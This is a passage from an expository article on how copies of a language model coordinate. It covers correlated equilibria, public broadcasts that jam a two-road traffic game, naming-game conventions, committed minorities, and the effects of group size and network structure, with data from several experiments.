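Wang's other experiment comes closer to that. Twelve copies moved along a three-lane track, six in each direction, all at the same time. On average, about three of GPT-6.2 Astra's copies were stuck in each round without the die, and fewer than one and a half with it. Claude's answers already varied enough for its copies to sort themselves into one-way lanes, and the die only slowed them down, from round 49 to round 72 in one pair of runs and from 62 to 76 in the other. Wang ran each condition only once, so differences of this size could be luck.

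### The price when copies must match

Most teams have to match on some decisions and differ on others, so a deployer needs to know how each way of breaking the symmetry affects matching. Yuan and colleagues measured both kinds of decision with the same targets and the same temperature, 0.7. The copies took whatever action seemed most useful in the first three rows below and followed the remedy in the rest.

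| What sets the two copies apart | Success when they must differ | Success when they must match |
|---|---|---|
| Role names | 41% | 97% |
| Role names, and lists in opposite orders | 95% | 0% |
| Role names, and a different model for one copy | 53% | 99% |
| Remedy, nothing to tell them apart | 13% | 100% |
| Remedy, identity numbers | 99% | 100% |
| Remedy, role names | 99% | 100% |

Identity numbers and roles don't make it harder for copies to choose the same thing, because a copy can ignore them when they don't matter. They help copies choose differently only if the copies have a rule that turns each label into a choice. A deployer can write that rule directly ("worker 1 uses server A") or have the copies derive it. Having the copies derive it is more useful when the work changes from one step to the next.

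Copies find it much harder to ignore differences in the information they receive. When they saw the targets in opposite orders, they nearly always chose different ones, because each started from the top of its own list, but they never completed the task that required them to match. This happened even though the rules included a note that the orders might differ. A program could easily create such a difference by accident, for example by listing each copy's open tickets in whatever order they arrived.

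Using different models had mixed results. In the table, a partner from another family (Gemma 4 26B) helped a little with differing and didn't reduce matching, while a weaker partner from the same family, Qwen3.5-9B, lowered matching to 78%. Pairing different models did more harm to matching on the open questions that Ballestero and colleagues asked. It made collisions rarer, but cut agreement from 72% to 52% when the models had to match. This is probably because both models in the table's tests could see the same list of targets, whereas an open question gave them nothing in common to start from.

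In principle, giving copies a die doesn't hurt them when they have to match, because they can ignore it. Nobody has yet tested whether they do. They can't ignore temperature in the same way, because it applies to every decision. Even when copies use dice well, some still collide, so they need a way to notice collisions and try again. Giving the copies different roles can prevent collisions on the first try.

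A random number can help copies choose differently if each copy gets its own, or choose alike if they all get the same one. The shared identifier that made the groups of four fail would have been ideal if all four had needed to make the same choice. A deployer can use the same field in the prompt for either purpose.

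## Messages that every copy reads

Two diners who prefer different restaurants can choose between them with a coin toss that both see. Copies of a model often share a similar signal, because they all read the same status page, the same news or the same system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a task). Such a message can determine which equilibrium the copies settle on, even if its author didn't intend it to. It can also keep them in a pattern that isn't an equilibrium, such as one that adds more than half an hour to a one-hour trip.

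### Correlated equilibrium

Robert Aumann began the theory of such signals in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974). He let players base their choices on outside events, even ones whose odds they might disagree about, such as elections and horse races. In one of his examples, a device draws A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether the draw was A, and player 2 learns only whether it was C.

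The device works well in the game of chicken from the first section, whose payoffs come from Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each driver goes straight on hearing "yes" and swerves on hearing "no". If the device draws A, only driver 1 goes straight; if it draws B, both swerve; and if it draws C, only driver 2 goes straight. They never crash, and each earns (7 + 6 + 2)/3 = 5 on average, compared with 4.67 in the mixed equilibrium.

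Neither driver has a reason to depart from this plan. If driver 1 hears "yes", driver 2 has heard "no" and will swerve, so going straight earns 7 and swerving would earn 6. If driver 1 hears "no", the device drew B or C, and driver 2 is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving then earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, while going straight would earn (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. The same reasoning applies to driver 2.

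In the general definition, a mediator draws one cell of the payoff table, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player which action to take. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player who hears a recommendation would gain by disobeying it while the others obey. For every player i, every action a that the mediator might recommend to i, and every alternative b,

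Σ p(a, s₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0.

Here p is the probability of a cell, uᵢ is player i's payoff, and the sum runs over everything the mediator might tell the other players to do. Every Nash equilibrium and every lottery over Nash equilibria meets this condition.

Aumann also proved that nobody has to build the device. Suppose the players start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have observed since. If it is also common knowledge that each one maximises its expected payoff given what it knows, their choices form a correlated equilibrium, whatever they have observed. A timestamp or a headline could therefore replace the mediator. Copies of one model probably come closer than most people to starting from the same probabilities, but it is doubtful that they have common knowledge that each maximises its expected payoff.

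### Whoever writes the device picks the outcome

A game usually has many correlated equilibria, and the definition doesn't determine which one is played, as with Nash equilibrium. With correlated equilibria, however, somebody can choose one deliberately. The conditions are linear in the probabilities, so a coordinator can use linear programming, a standard method for maximising or minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu, 2026) states the task as minimising a cost to the whole system over all correlated equilibria.

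For chicken, let p be the probability that both drivers swerve, q₁ that only driver 1 does, q₂ that only driver 2 does, and r that they crash. Drivers will obey advice to swerve if 2q₁ ≥ p and 2q₂ ≥ p, and advice to go straight if q₁ ≥ 2r and q₂ ≥ 2r. Within those limits, the result depends on what the coordinator wants:

| Coordinator's aim | p | q₁ | q₂ | r | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
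| Highest total | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 5.25, 5.25 |
| Best for driver 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7, 2 |
| Lowest total | 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 3.6, 3.6 |

In every row, each driver follows the advice out of self-interest. With the last device, they crash one time in five and both do worse than in the mixed equilibrium, but neither can gain by being the only one to ignore the advice.

The calculation becomes difficult with many players because the number of joint outcomes grows exponentially. Im and colleagues simulated an airport where a coordinator recommends which aircraft should leave the gate and five airlines decide whether to comply. Once there were nine aircraft, the full calculation took longer than the four minutes the coordinator had for each decision. A shortcut that considers only lotteries over pure equilibria finished well within the limit with 14 aircraft, though it produced somewhat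 longer flight delays. The problem can be much smaller when the players are identical copies. Fifty copies choosing between two roads have more than a thousand trillion joint outcomes, but if the roads and copies are interchangeable, only the number of copies on each road matters.

A device is useful only if players follow it. In *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, a review named after Aumann's original paper, Forges and Ray (2024) report that the vast majority of people in recent experiments followed a mediator's recommendations, though it is hard to tell why. They also describe a game whose only correlated equilibrium pays each player 3. If both players commit to obeying a certain device before hearing its advice, they get 4 each, and a player who refuses to commit gets at most 2⅔. Copies trained to follow instructions may behave as if they had made such a commitment.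 Whoever writes their instructions could then obtain outcomes that self-interested players would never sustain, such as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

It is harder to predict what copies will do without knowing the device. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, allow players to disobey when the loss is small, then select the most evenly spread distribution that remains. They compared this rule with a standard model in which players make independent errors, using data that included 201,600 decisions by six OpenAI models. Their rule fitted play between models better overall, which is partly to be expected because it has a separate adjustable tolerance for every player and action.

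### Private advice and public text

A system prompt or a news item gives every reader the same message, unlike the device in chicken, which gives the two drivers different ones. This changes what the prompt or news item can achieve.

In the server task, a mediator could privately tell one copy to use server A and the other to use server B. A status page that lists server A as free may send both copies there, unless it also refers to something that already differs between them, such as a worker number. For the file-name task, a public line naming the file is enough.

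Public signals are also more limited when interests conflict. Everyone knows what everyone else has read, so rational players will follow a message only if it leads to a Nash equilibrium. A public message telling both drivers to swerve would fail, because each would then go straight. Using a public coin toss to choose between chicken's two pure equilibria gives each driver 4.5 on average, less than the 4.67 they get in the mixed equilibrium. The private device that maximises their total payoff gives each driver 5.25.

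A public signal can coordinate its readers even if it contains no useful information. Economists call such a signal a sunspot. According to Morris and Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), the name is ironic because William Jevons, who brought sunspots into economics in the nineteenth century, believed that they really affected an agricultural economy.

### Why public messages carry extra weight

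Most messages do contain some information, and Morris and Shin studied how people weigh it. In their model, many agents each choose a number. Each agent wants its number to be close both to an unknown quantity, such as the right price for an asset, and to the numbers the others choose. The parameter r, between 0 and 1, measures how much agents care about matching the others. Every agent sees the same public signal, with precision α, and its own private signal, with precision β. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the signal's error.

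An agent that cared only about the unknown quantity would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium the weight is instead

α / (α + β(1 − r)).

If the two signals are equally precise, the public one gets a weight of 1/2 when r is 0, 2/3 when r is 0.5 and 5/6 when r is 0.8. The weight rises because an agent knows that the others have seen the public signal but not its own private one. It therefore expects their estimates to be closer to the public signal than its own is, and its guess about what they expect of others is closer still. Although the agents are perfectly rational, any error in the public signal affects them all by more than the signal's precision justifies.

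Morris and Shin concluded that publishing more accurate information can sometimes do harm. As an example, they report that Australia moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because of concern that errors in the monthly ones were making financial markets too volatile. Svensson, in *The Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the model supports transparency except in very special circumstances. Morris and Shin's own formula supports his reply, since a small improvement in the public signal reduces welfare only if private information is more than eight times as precise as that signal, whatever the value of r. Copies started from the same prompt have hardly any private information, so a more accurate public message should help them in a matching task.

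The result reverses when agents want to avoid one another. Morris and Shin show that agents then give their private information extra weight, because acting on it makes their choices less alike. Theory suggests that drivers choosing between two roads, for example, should be wary of following a public message, but copies of one model have little other information to use.

### One sentence about other drivers

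The road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, mentioned in the last section, tested how copies respond to public messages in this situation. Fifty agents, each a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning switched off, commuted for 60 simulated days. If n of the N drivers chose a road, the trip on it took 20 + 80n/N minutes. An even split therefore gave everyone 60 minutes, and a road that everybody chose took 100. If a fraction p took one road, the average trip lasted

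60 + 160(p − ½)² minutes.

The computer assigned roads at random on the first day. After that, each agent read the rules, the roads it had taken and its travel times for the last five days, and a traffic broadcast. The prompt also included an instruction to consider how the other drivers might react to the same information. The agents could not communicate.

Ezaki and colleagues compared four broadcasts and ran each one ten times. The first contained no report, and the second gave yesterday's travel time on both roads. The third was a tip naming the road that had been less crowded. The fourth added one sentence to the tip, warning that many other drivers would probably read it too and crowd onto that road.

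| Broadcast | Average trip | Agents changing road each day | Agents taking yesterday's emptier road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 96 min | 99% | 96% |
| Yesterday's times | 71 min | 66% | 69% |
| Tip | 64 min | 71% | 54% |
| Tip and warning | 95 min | 7% | 4% |

The tip alone brought the agents close to the 60.8 minutes that independent coin tosses would give. When the broadcast also warned that drivers would rush to the empty road, nearly all the agents stayed on the crowded one, apparently because they expected the others to leave it. The other road remained almost empty, so the next day's broadcast named it again, with the same warning.

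This resting state was not an equilibrium. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a trip on the crowded road took 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would have been the fourth driver on the other road and arrived in 26.4 minutes, saving about 69 minutes. It wasn't a correlated equilibrium either, since an agent that treated the broadcast as advice to stay would have gained by disobeying. Every even split is a pure equilibrium of the game, and 50 drivers can divide evenly in about 126 trillion ways.

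The agents had plenty of time to learn this from experience, but all ten populations were still stuck when Ezaki and colleagues extended the runs to 100 days. In smaller groups of 20, agents that reached the empty road almost always went back to the crowded one the next day, and agents that had a slow trip switched only 3% of the time. Of the reasons that agents gave in one run, 89% mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, compared with 61% with the tip alone. These one-sentence explanations fit the account above, but they may not describe what produced the choices.

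The results were about equally bad with no report and with the warning, because the cost formula depends only on how far the agents are from an even split. Without a report, nearly everyone moved to yesterday's emptier road, so the traffic jam changed roads every day. With the warning, nearly everyone avoided that road, so the jam stayed where it was.

Adding accurate figures didn't reliably help. When Ezaki and colleagues put yesterday's travel times after the tip, the average trip rose from 64 to 80 minutes because too many agents followed the tip. When they put the travel times after the warning, the average trip fell from 95 to 86 minutes, and only 13% of agents took the road that the figures showed to be faster. The wording of the warning also mattered. A more forceful version put nearly every agent on the same road, and trips took almost 100 minutes. With one of two paraphrases, trips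 took 83 minutes.

### Warning only some of the agents

Ezaki and colleagues also gave the warning to some agents in a group of 20 and yesterday's times to the rest:

| Agents warned | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trip | 71 min | 65 min | 69 min | 80 min | 95 min |

Warning a quarter of the agents worked better than warning all or none. Agents that read the times chose the emptier road too often, about 70% of the time, while warned agents chose it only about 4% of the time. At these rates, a group with 30% of its agents warned would divide evenly on average. Groups of 50 did best with 12 warned agents, at about 63.5 minutes. The two messages thus partly served the same purpose as roles, by giving copies of one model different policies.

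The right proportion depends on how strongly the model responds to each message, which a deployer would have to measure. The responses also changed somewhat when the groups mixed, and the roads were less balanced near the best point than the simple average predicts.

### Other models and more reasoning

The warning had a different effect on other models. This table gives averages over five runs:

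| Model | Trip with tip | Trip with warning | Following the tip | Following it when warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65 min | 94 min | 56% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 67 min | 70 min | 69% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 min | 75 min | 58% | 21% |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 min | 78 min | 36% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92 min | 90 min | 5% | 7% |
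| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 min | 88 min | 26% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 min | 83 min | 24% | 13% |

The warning made agents avoid the named road more in every row except GPT-6 Luna's with medium reasoning, where they were already avoiding it almost completely. It added little to travel times for Claude and Gemini, partly because most of their agents had avoided the road after reading only the tip. A test on Claude would therefore have made the warning look fairly harmless, even though it did a lot of damage with GPT-5.4 mini.

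Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini when it read the warning, and none of its populations got stuck. Reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-6 Luna. At medium reasoning, its default, all ten populations settled on one road, including the five that never saw a warning. In one of those five runs, 88% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding. Luna's copies all seem to have produced the same warning in their own reasoning, so removing the sentence from the broadcast would not have helped a deployer.

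### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people, who played for 40 rounds in groups of 20 and earned a larger bonus for shorter trips. Six groups read yesterday's times and averaged 62.0 minutes per trip. The other six read the tip with the warning and averaged 61.8 minutes. Both averages are about what choosing by coin toss would give. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 minutes with yesterday's times and 96 minutes with the tip and warning.

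People differed from one another in ways that largely cancelled out. Thirty-eight said they usually responded to the tip and warning by taking the faster-looking road, while 47 said they usually took the other one because they expected people to switch. Those who followed the tip early in a session mostly followed it later as well. The GPT agents hardly differed from one another, and 98 out of 100 followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of days. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because only the agents' prompt asked them to think about how others would react.

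Another 240 people shared the roads with GPT agents in 24 groups of 20, and everyone read the tip and the warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents but not how many.

| Agents in the group | Average trip, everyone | People | Agents | People following the tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 min | 61 min | 61 min | 65% |
| 10 | 62 min | 57 min | 67 min | 83% |
| 15 | 71 min | 44 min | 80 min | 91% |

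The agents almost completely avoided the named road in all these groups, and people increasingly used it. There were enough people to balance the roads when a group had five agents, but not when it had 15. Even if all five people in a 15-agent group took the named road, their trip would take 40 minutes and the agents' trip on the other road would take 80, which is close to what happened.

People could exploit this pattern without knowing who caused it. On average, they guessed that 63% of their group were AI agents when the true share was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%. They mostly stayed on a road after a fast trip and left it after a slow one, which was enough for them to find the empty road.

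Trips in the groups with ten agents averaged 62 minutes, but the agents' trips took nine minutes longer than the people's. A planner who saw only the average would conclude that the roads were working well and miss this difference. If each agent had been travelling for a client, the clients would have borne the delay. The experiment measured only the times in the game, so it did not test whether people who delegate would lose out in this way.

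### System prompts and news feeds

The warning reads like responsible advice, and a driver who took it seriously once would be acting sensibly. Whoever wrote it wouldn't need to want a traffic jam, or even to know that the readers were copies of one model. The harm appears only when many agents read the same sentence, so a developer who tested a single agent would probably see a plausible choice with a plausible reason.

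System prompts can have this effect because every copy reads them before every decision. In the experiment, every agent's prompt included an instruction to consider other drivers' reactions, under all four broadcasts. Ezaki and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may have encouraged agents to anticipate one another, but they did not run the game without it, so nobody knows how much of the jam it caused. A deployer might add a similar line to the instructions for a team of copies, reminding them that other workers can see the same queue of tasks. If the copies respond as the drivers did, they will all avoid the most obvious task.

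News feeds and status pages reach further, since copies working for unrelated deployers may read the same page. Whoever writes that page then influences how all of them use a shared resource, without having agreed to coordinate them. Morris and Shin say central banks have learned to be wary of public remarks for a similar reason. People who write traffic bulletins or server status pages may have less reason to think about this influence.

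The influence can also be immediate, even after 30 days of shared experience. In five runs, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the travel times with the tip and warning on day 31, and that day none of the 50 agents in any run took the road that the tip named. In five other runs, they replaced the tip and warning with the travel times, and between 96% and 100% of the agents chose the road that had been less crowded the day before. At first this moved the jam to the other road, but over the following days trips shortened to between 67 and 74 minutes, about as long as for agents that had read the travel times from the start.

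## How earlier choices settle a convention among many copies

The drivers on the two roads dropped a month's habits in one day when the broadcast changed. Many groups of copies have no broadcast, but a record of earlier choices can be enough to select an equilibrium. The record can be, for example, the files in a shared folder or the last few exchanges that the deployer's software adds to each prompt.

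Two copies that each pick a file name at random from ten need ten tries on average to match. If both can see which name worked, they can keep using it, as Crawford and Haller's players do after matching by chance. Agreement is harder among many copies that meet in pairs. One pair may succeed with results.csv and another with output.csv, and the group will agree only if one name replaces the other.

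### Rare mistakes and the long run

In 1993 Peyton Young and, separately, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob studied which convention a group would follow in the long run. In their models, people usually choose the best reply to what others have done recently but occasionally make a mistake. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the group spends in it does not approach zero as the chance of a mistake does.

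In this example, ten copies repeatedly play the stag hunt from the first section. Before each round, every copy reads how many of the ten hunted the stag last time and chooses the better reply. Hunting the stag is better only if more than 7/9 of the copies hunted it, which means at least eight. If all ten are hunting the stag, three mistakes in one round are enough to make everyone switch to the rabbit, because only seven hunted the stag, but switching back then takes eight mistakes in one round.

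If each copy makes a mistake 5% of the time, three or more make one in the same round about once in 87 rounds, and eight or more about once in 620 million. The group therefore spends nearly all its time hunting the rabbit, wherever it began. Only the rabbit equilibrium is stochastically stable here, and in two-player games of this kind the stochastically stable equilibrium is generally the risk-dominant one.

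The theory doesn't select a file name, because in a matching game with two equally good names, it takes as many mistakes to leave one as to leave the other. Even when the theory does select an equilibrium, a group may take too long to reach it for the prediction to matter. With a hundred copies, leaving the stag takes 23 mistakes in one round, which happens about once in 1.5 billion rounds at the same error rate, so a large group that starts by hunting stag will in practice keep doing so. These figures hold only if copies make mistakes independently. Copies that read the same misleading line may all make the same mistake, which would make such switches much more common.

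### The naming game

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested whether copies that met only in pairs would form a convention. They used the naming game, a standard model of how a population comes to share a word. At each step, the computer picked two copies at random from a group of 24. Each copy chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't.

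Each copy's prompt listed its last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points. The prompt described a game between two players and didn't mention a larger group. Copies earned points for agreeing within a pair, and they weren't instructed to reach agreement across all 24.

The models were Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024. Every model's groups settled on a single letter, and all except Llama 2's did so by the fifteenth group-wide round. Groups of up to 200 copies of Llama 3 agreed at a similar speed.

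When Llama 3 could choose any letter of the alphabet, groups of its copies always settled on A, the letter that a copy with no history already preferred. A is a default answer of the kind described earlier, and the history of choices only spread it through the group.

### A bias that needs a history

More surprisingly, groups often favored one name even when single copies had no such default. Ashery and colleagues offered copies only Q and M, which single copies of all four models chose about equally often when they had no history. Yet groups settled on M in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1 and 36 of 40 with Llama 2. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet they settled on M in 26 of 40, which is weaker evidence because a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The result also depended on which names were offered. Llama 3's groups always chose X over Y and Alice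 over Bob, but they chose F over J in only 24 of 40 runs.

Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 through a copy's first three interactions. After one match, the copy nearly always repeated its letter, and after one mismatch it nearly always switched to its partner's. Neither habit favours M or Q overall. The bias appeared at the third interaction. A copy that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters in this history were swapped, the copy chose Q only 45% of the time, whereas a copy that treated the letters alike would have chosen Q 85% of the time.

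Over the most likely histories, copies chose M 56% of the time at this stage. More copies then met partners who chose M, matched with them and chose M again, so this small lead grew until the whole group agreed on M.

A single copy can show this bias after certain histories, so a test on one copy could find it if the copy were given such a history. Ashery and colleagues call it a collective bias that is absent from individual copies, but that is true only of copies with an empty memory or a history that doesn't produce the bias. Instruction tuning doesn't seem to be the only cause, since a version of Llama 3.1 without it also developed a bias toward one of two random strings that it had initially chosen about equally often.

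### How many committed copies overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues then started groups in which every copy remembered only one of the two letters, and added a committed minority of copies that always chose the other. The supplement to *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* lists how many it took to convert the rest:

| Model | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
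| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The Llama 3 row is not quite comparable, because those copies remembered only three interactions and played in a larger group, and each test was run three times instead of ten.

Experiments with people suggest that about a quarter of a group can overturn a convention. Claude's threshold of 21% is close to that, but other models' thresholds vary so widely that the human figure is little help to a deployer. One committed copy in 48 was enough to move Llama 3 from Q to M, while Llama 2 switched from M to Q only when two-thirds of the group had committed to Q. Groups of Llama 3.1 drifted from Q to M without any committed copies, even though every copy remembered only successful matches on Q.

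The threshold probably also depends on who meets whom. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping and Convergence* (2026), which simulates agents with fixed rules instead of language models, reports that the threshold varies with how the agents are connected and how much they move.

### Were the copies repeating what they had read?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that these conventions may not have arisen spontaneously. They pointed to a rule in the simulation's code that removed other names from a copy's list after a match. Such a rule pushes a group towards agreement whatever the model does.

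Barrie and Törnberg's main objection was that the models' training data probably included research on games like this one. They showed 14 models the rules and asked each one ten times whether the setup resembled a known theory in social science. Most models identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the successful choice as the best move after a match. They less reliably predicted that play would converge on one choice. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that the copies might simply be reproducing what they had learned about how players behave.

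In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defended their results. They asked models whether they faced one opponent or a population, and the models always answered that they faced one. The textbook advice for a game with one opponent is to stick with the first letter that works. If copies did this rigidly, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. The reply also cites the committed minorities and Llama 3.1's unprompted switch from Q to M, since a player following that advice would have kept the winning letter.

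The critique weakens any claim that language models develop conventions the way people do, because a model that can describe the game in advance isn't discovering how to play it. But knowing about coordination games gives a copy no reason to prefer M to Q, and it doesn't explain why 5 committed copies are enough with one model and 16 with another. The argument from committed minorities is weaker, because a player who understands these games would also change letters if its partners kept choosing the other one. The dispute matters less to a deployer than the outcome, since the group settles on M whether its copies learned to coordinate from research papers or elsewhere.

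### What changes when the group grows

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) modelled the game without the disputed rule. Each copy kept its last five exchanges in memory and could choose either of two words every time. Nearly all groups still reached agreement, so a convention can form without the rule.

With two words and up to five remembered exchanges, a copy can have only 1,365 histories. Flint and colleagues measured how likely a model was to choose each word after each one, then used those probabilities to simulate groups without calling the model again. They did this with eleven pairs of words for GPT-4o, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 and QwQ-32B, models from 2024 and early 2025. An earlier version of the paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment* (2025), reports that the effects hold across temperatures.

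When copies of a model interacted in groups of 24, some groups amplified a preference that single copies already had, others developed one that single copies lacked, and a few settled on the word that single copies tended to avoid. Single copies of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his".

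The number of copies also affected which convention they settled on. When GPT-4o's copies chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" 60% of the time in groups of 3, 72% in groups of 10, 98% in groups of 100 and practically always in groups of 1,000. A single copy of Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", and only groups of six or more reversed this preference. A deployer who tests a handful of copies and then launches hundreds could therefore get a different convention from the one that emerged in testing.

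Chance matters less in a larger group. Among three copies, one lucky match can fill everyone's memory within a few turns. Among thousands, lucky matches on the two words largely cancel out, and the share of copies with each history changes predictably. If xₖ is the share with history k, then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j),

where Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that a copy with history i has history k after meeting a copy with history j. The first term counts copies that leave history k as they gain new experience, and the sum counts those that arrive at it.

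Above a critical size, every simulated group that reached agreement settled on the same word, as the equation predicts. That size was 2 for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ-32B choosing between "Black" and "White". In two cases the equation predicts no lasting agreement, and large groups of Llama 3.1 failed to settle between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

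The prediction holds for groups whose copies all start with empty memories. For some models and pairs of words, agreement on either word is stable, so a large group that starts with a record of earlier choices can settle on a different word from the one predicted. Making the group larger removes the influence of early luck, but whoever supplies the record can still affect which word the group settles on.

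### How large a group can still agree

Copies in the naming game learn about the group one partner at a time. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), each copy instead saw everyone else's current choice. Half the copies started with one meaningless option and half with another. The computer then picked one copy at a time, showed it the list of the others' choices and asked which option it wanted to support. Copies had no memory of earlier steps and no reward for agreeing.

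Most models tended to follow the majority. Let m be one option's lead, meaning its share of the group minus the other option's share. The probability that a copy chooses it was close to

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1 and β, the majority force, measures how strongly the copy follows the others. If an option has 60% support, m is 0.2. A copy with β = 1 then chooses it about 60% of the time, so the majority doesn't grow. With β = 2, the copy chooses it 69% of the time, and the lead widens.

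A widening lead doesn't guarantee full agreement. Even when all the others agree, a copy departs from the majority with a probability of about e^(−2β), where β is the strength of the pull towards the majority. In a group of N copies, about N × e^(−2β) therefore disagree with the majority at any moment. That number is below one only if β is greater than ½ ln N, which is about 2 for 50 copies and 3.5 for 1,000. Larger groups therefore need a higher β, but for most models β falls as the list gets longer.

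The two trends meet at a critical size, beyond which the expected wait for full agreement grows exponentially. De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 copies for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well below its critical size at 1,000 copies, the largest group they tested. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never reached agreement, even in groups of 50. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the critical size rose steeply with their scores on a general knowledge test, so it may well be higher for newer models.

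The limits for the best of these models exceed the 150 to 300 people that informal human groups are thought to sustain. But when the paper was published in 2026, ScienceAlert noted that people coordinate through relationships, institutions and shared goals, while these agents saw only a list of choices. De Marzo told the outlet that the results don't show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

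The limit also depends on the setup, not just the model. Llama 3 70B has a critical size of about 30 here, yet 200 copies of it agreed in the naming game, so a deployer can't infer a safe group size from the model alone. In the naming game, copies had a memory and a reward for matching, and they didn't have to read a list of 199 choices, but nobody has tested which of these differences mattered.

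### When copies meet only their neighbours

In both of these experiments, any copy could influence any other. Real deployments often restrict contact, for instance by having each copy pass its work to a few others. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran the naming game with 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, each connected to exactly three others. They compared four decentralised networks, where short chains of contacts link every pair of copies, with four centralised ones, which mostly consist of tight clusters joined by a few bridges. Each copy chose among ten letters and remembered its last 2, 5 or 10 interactions.

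| Network | Interactions remembered | Pairs matching at the end | Steps until the group settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralised | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

The groups that settled fastest did not agree the most. A group counted as settled once the number of letters in use stopped falling, even if its members still used different letters. Clusters with long memories soon fixed on different letters and kept them. Centralised networks ended with more letters in use than decentralised ones, and longer memories left more letters in use in both.

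The copies' choices fitted a rule called fictitious play, which helps explain this. Under this rule, a player assumes that its partners will keep choosing as they have recently and picks the best reply. A copy that remembers ten interactions still counts letters that its partners have stopped using. Copies that linked separate clusters matched less often than their neighbours did, because they received conflicting letters from each side, and longer memories made this worse.

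Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran full groups only with Gemini, but they also gave 240 of Gemini's histories to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Claude chose the same letter as Gemini about 95% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did so about 94% of the time. The rule for choosing is therefore probably not specific to Gemini, though this doesn't show that full groups of the other models would split in the same way.

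A deployer who monitors only whether neighbouring copies work well together could miss the split. Nine out of ten handovers may succeed while two parts of the system use different file names, and the failures will occur mostly where those parts meet.

### Precedents that outlast the copies that set them

Copies can keep a convention after the pressure that created it has gone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with the list of choices using nine models, including GPT-5 Mini, and 100 pairs of opinions. Because models prefer some opinions to others, they added a bias h to the earlier formula:

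P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

The bias h acts like extra votes for the favoured opinion. If h is small enough relative to β, a large majority for the disfavoured opinion can still sustain itself. With β = 2, for example, this is possible when h is below about 0.27.

Groups of 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B always settled on "gender self-identification" when they started evenly divided between it and "biological sex classification". When 70% of the copies started with biological sex classification, some groups settled on it and others on self-identification. When 90% did, nearly all groups settled on it. The same model settled on renewable energy over fossil fuels from every starting point. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, whether or not that choice is harmful.

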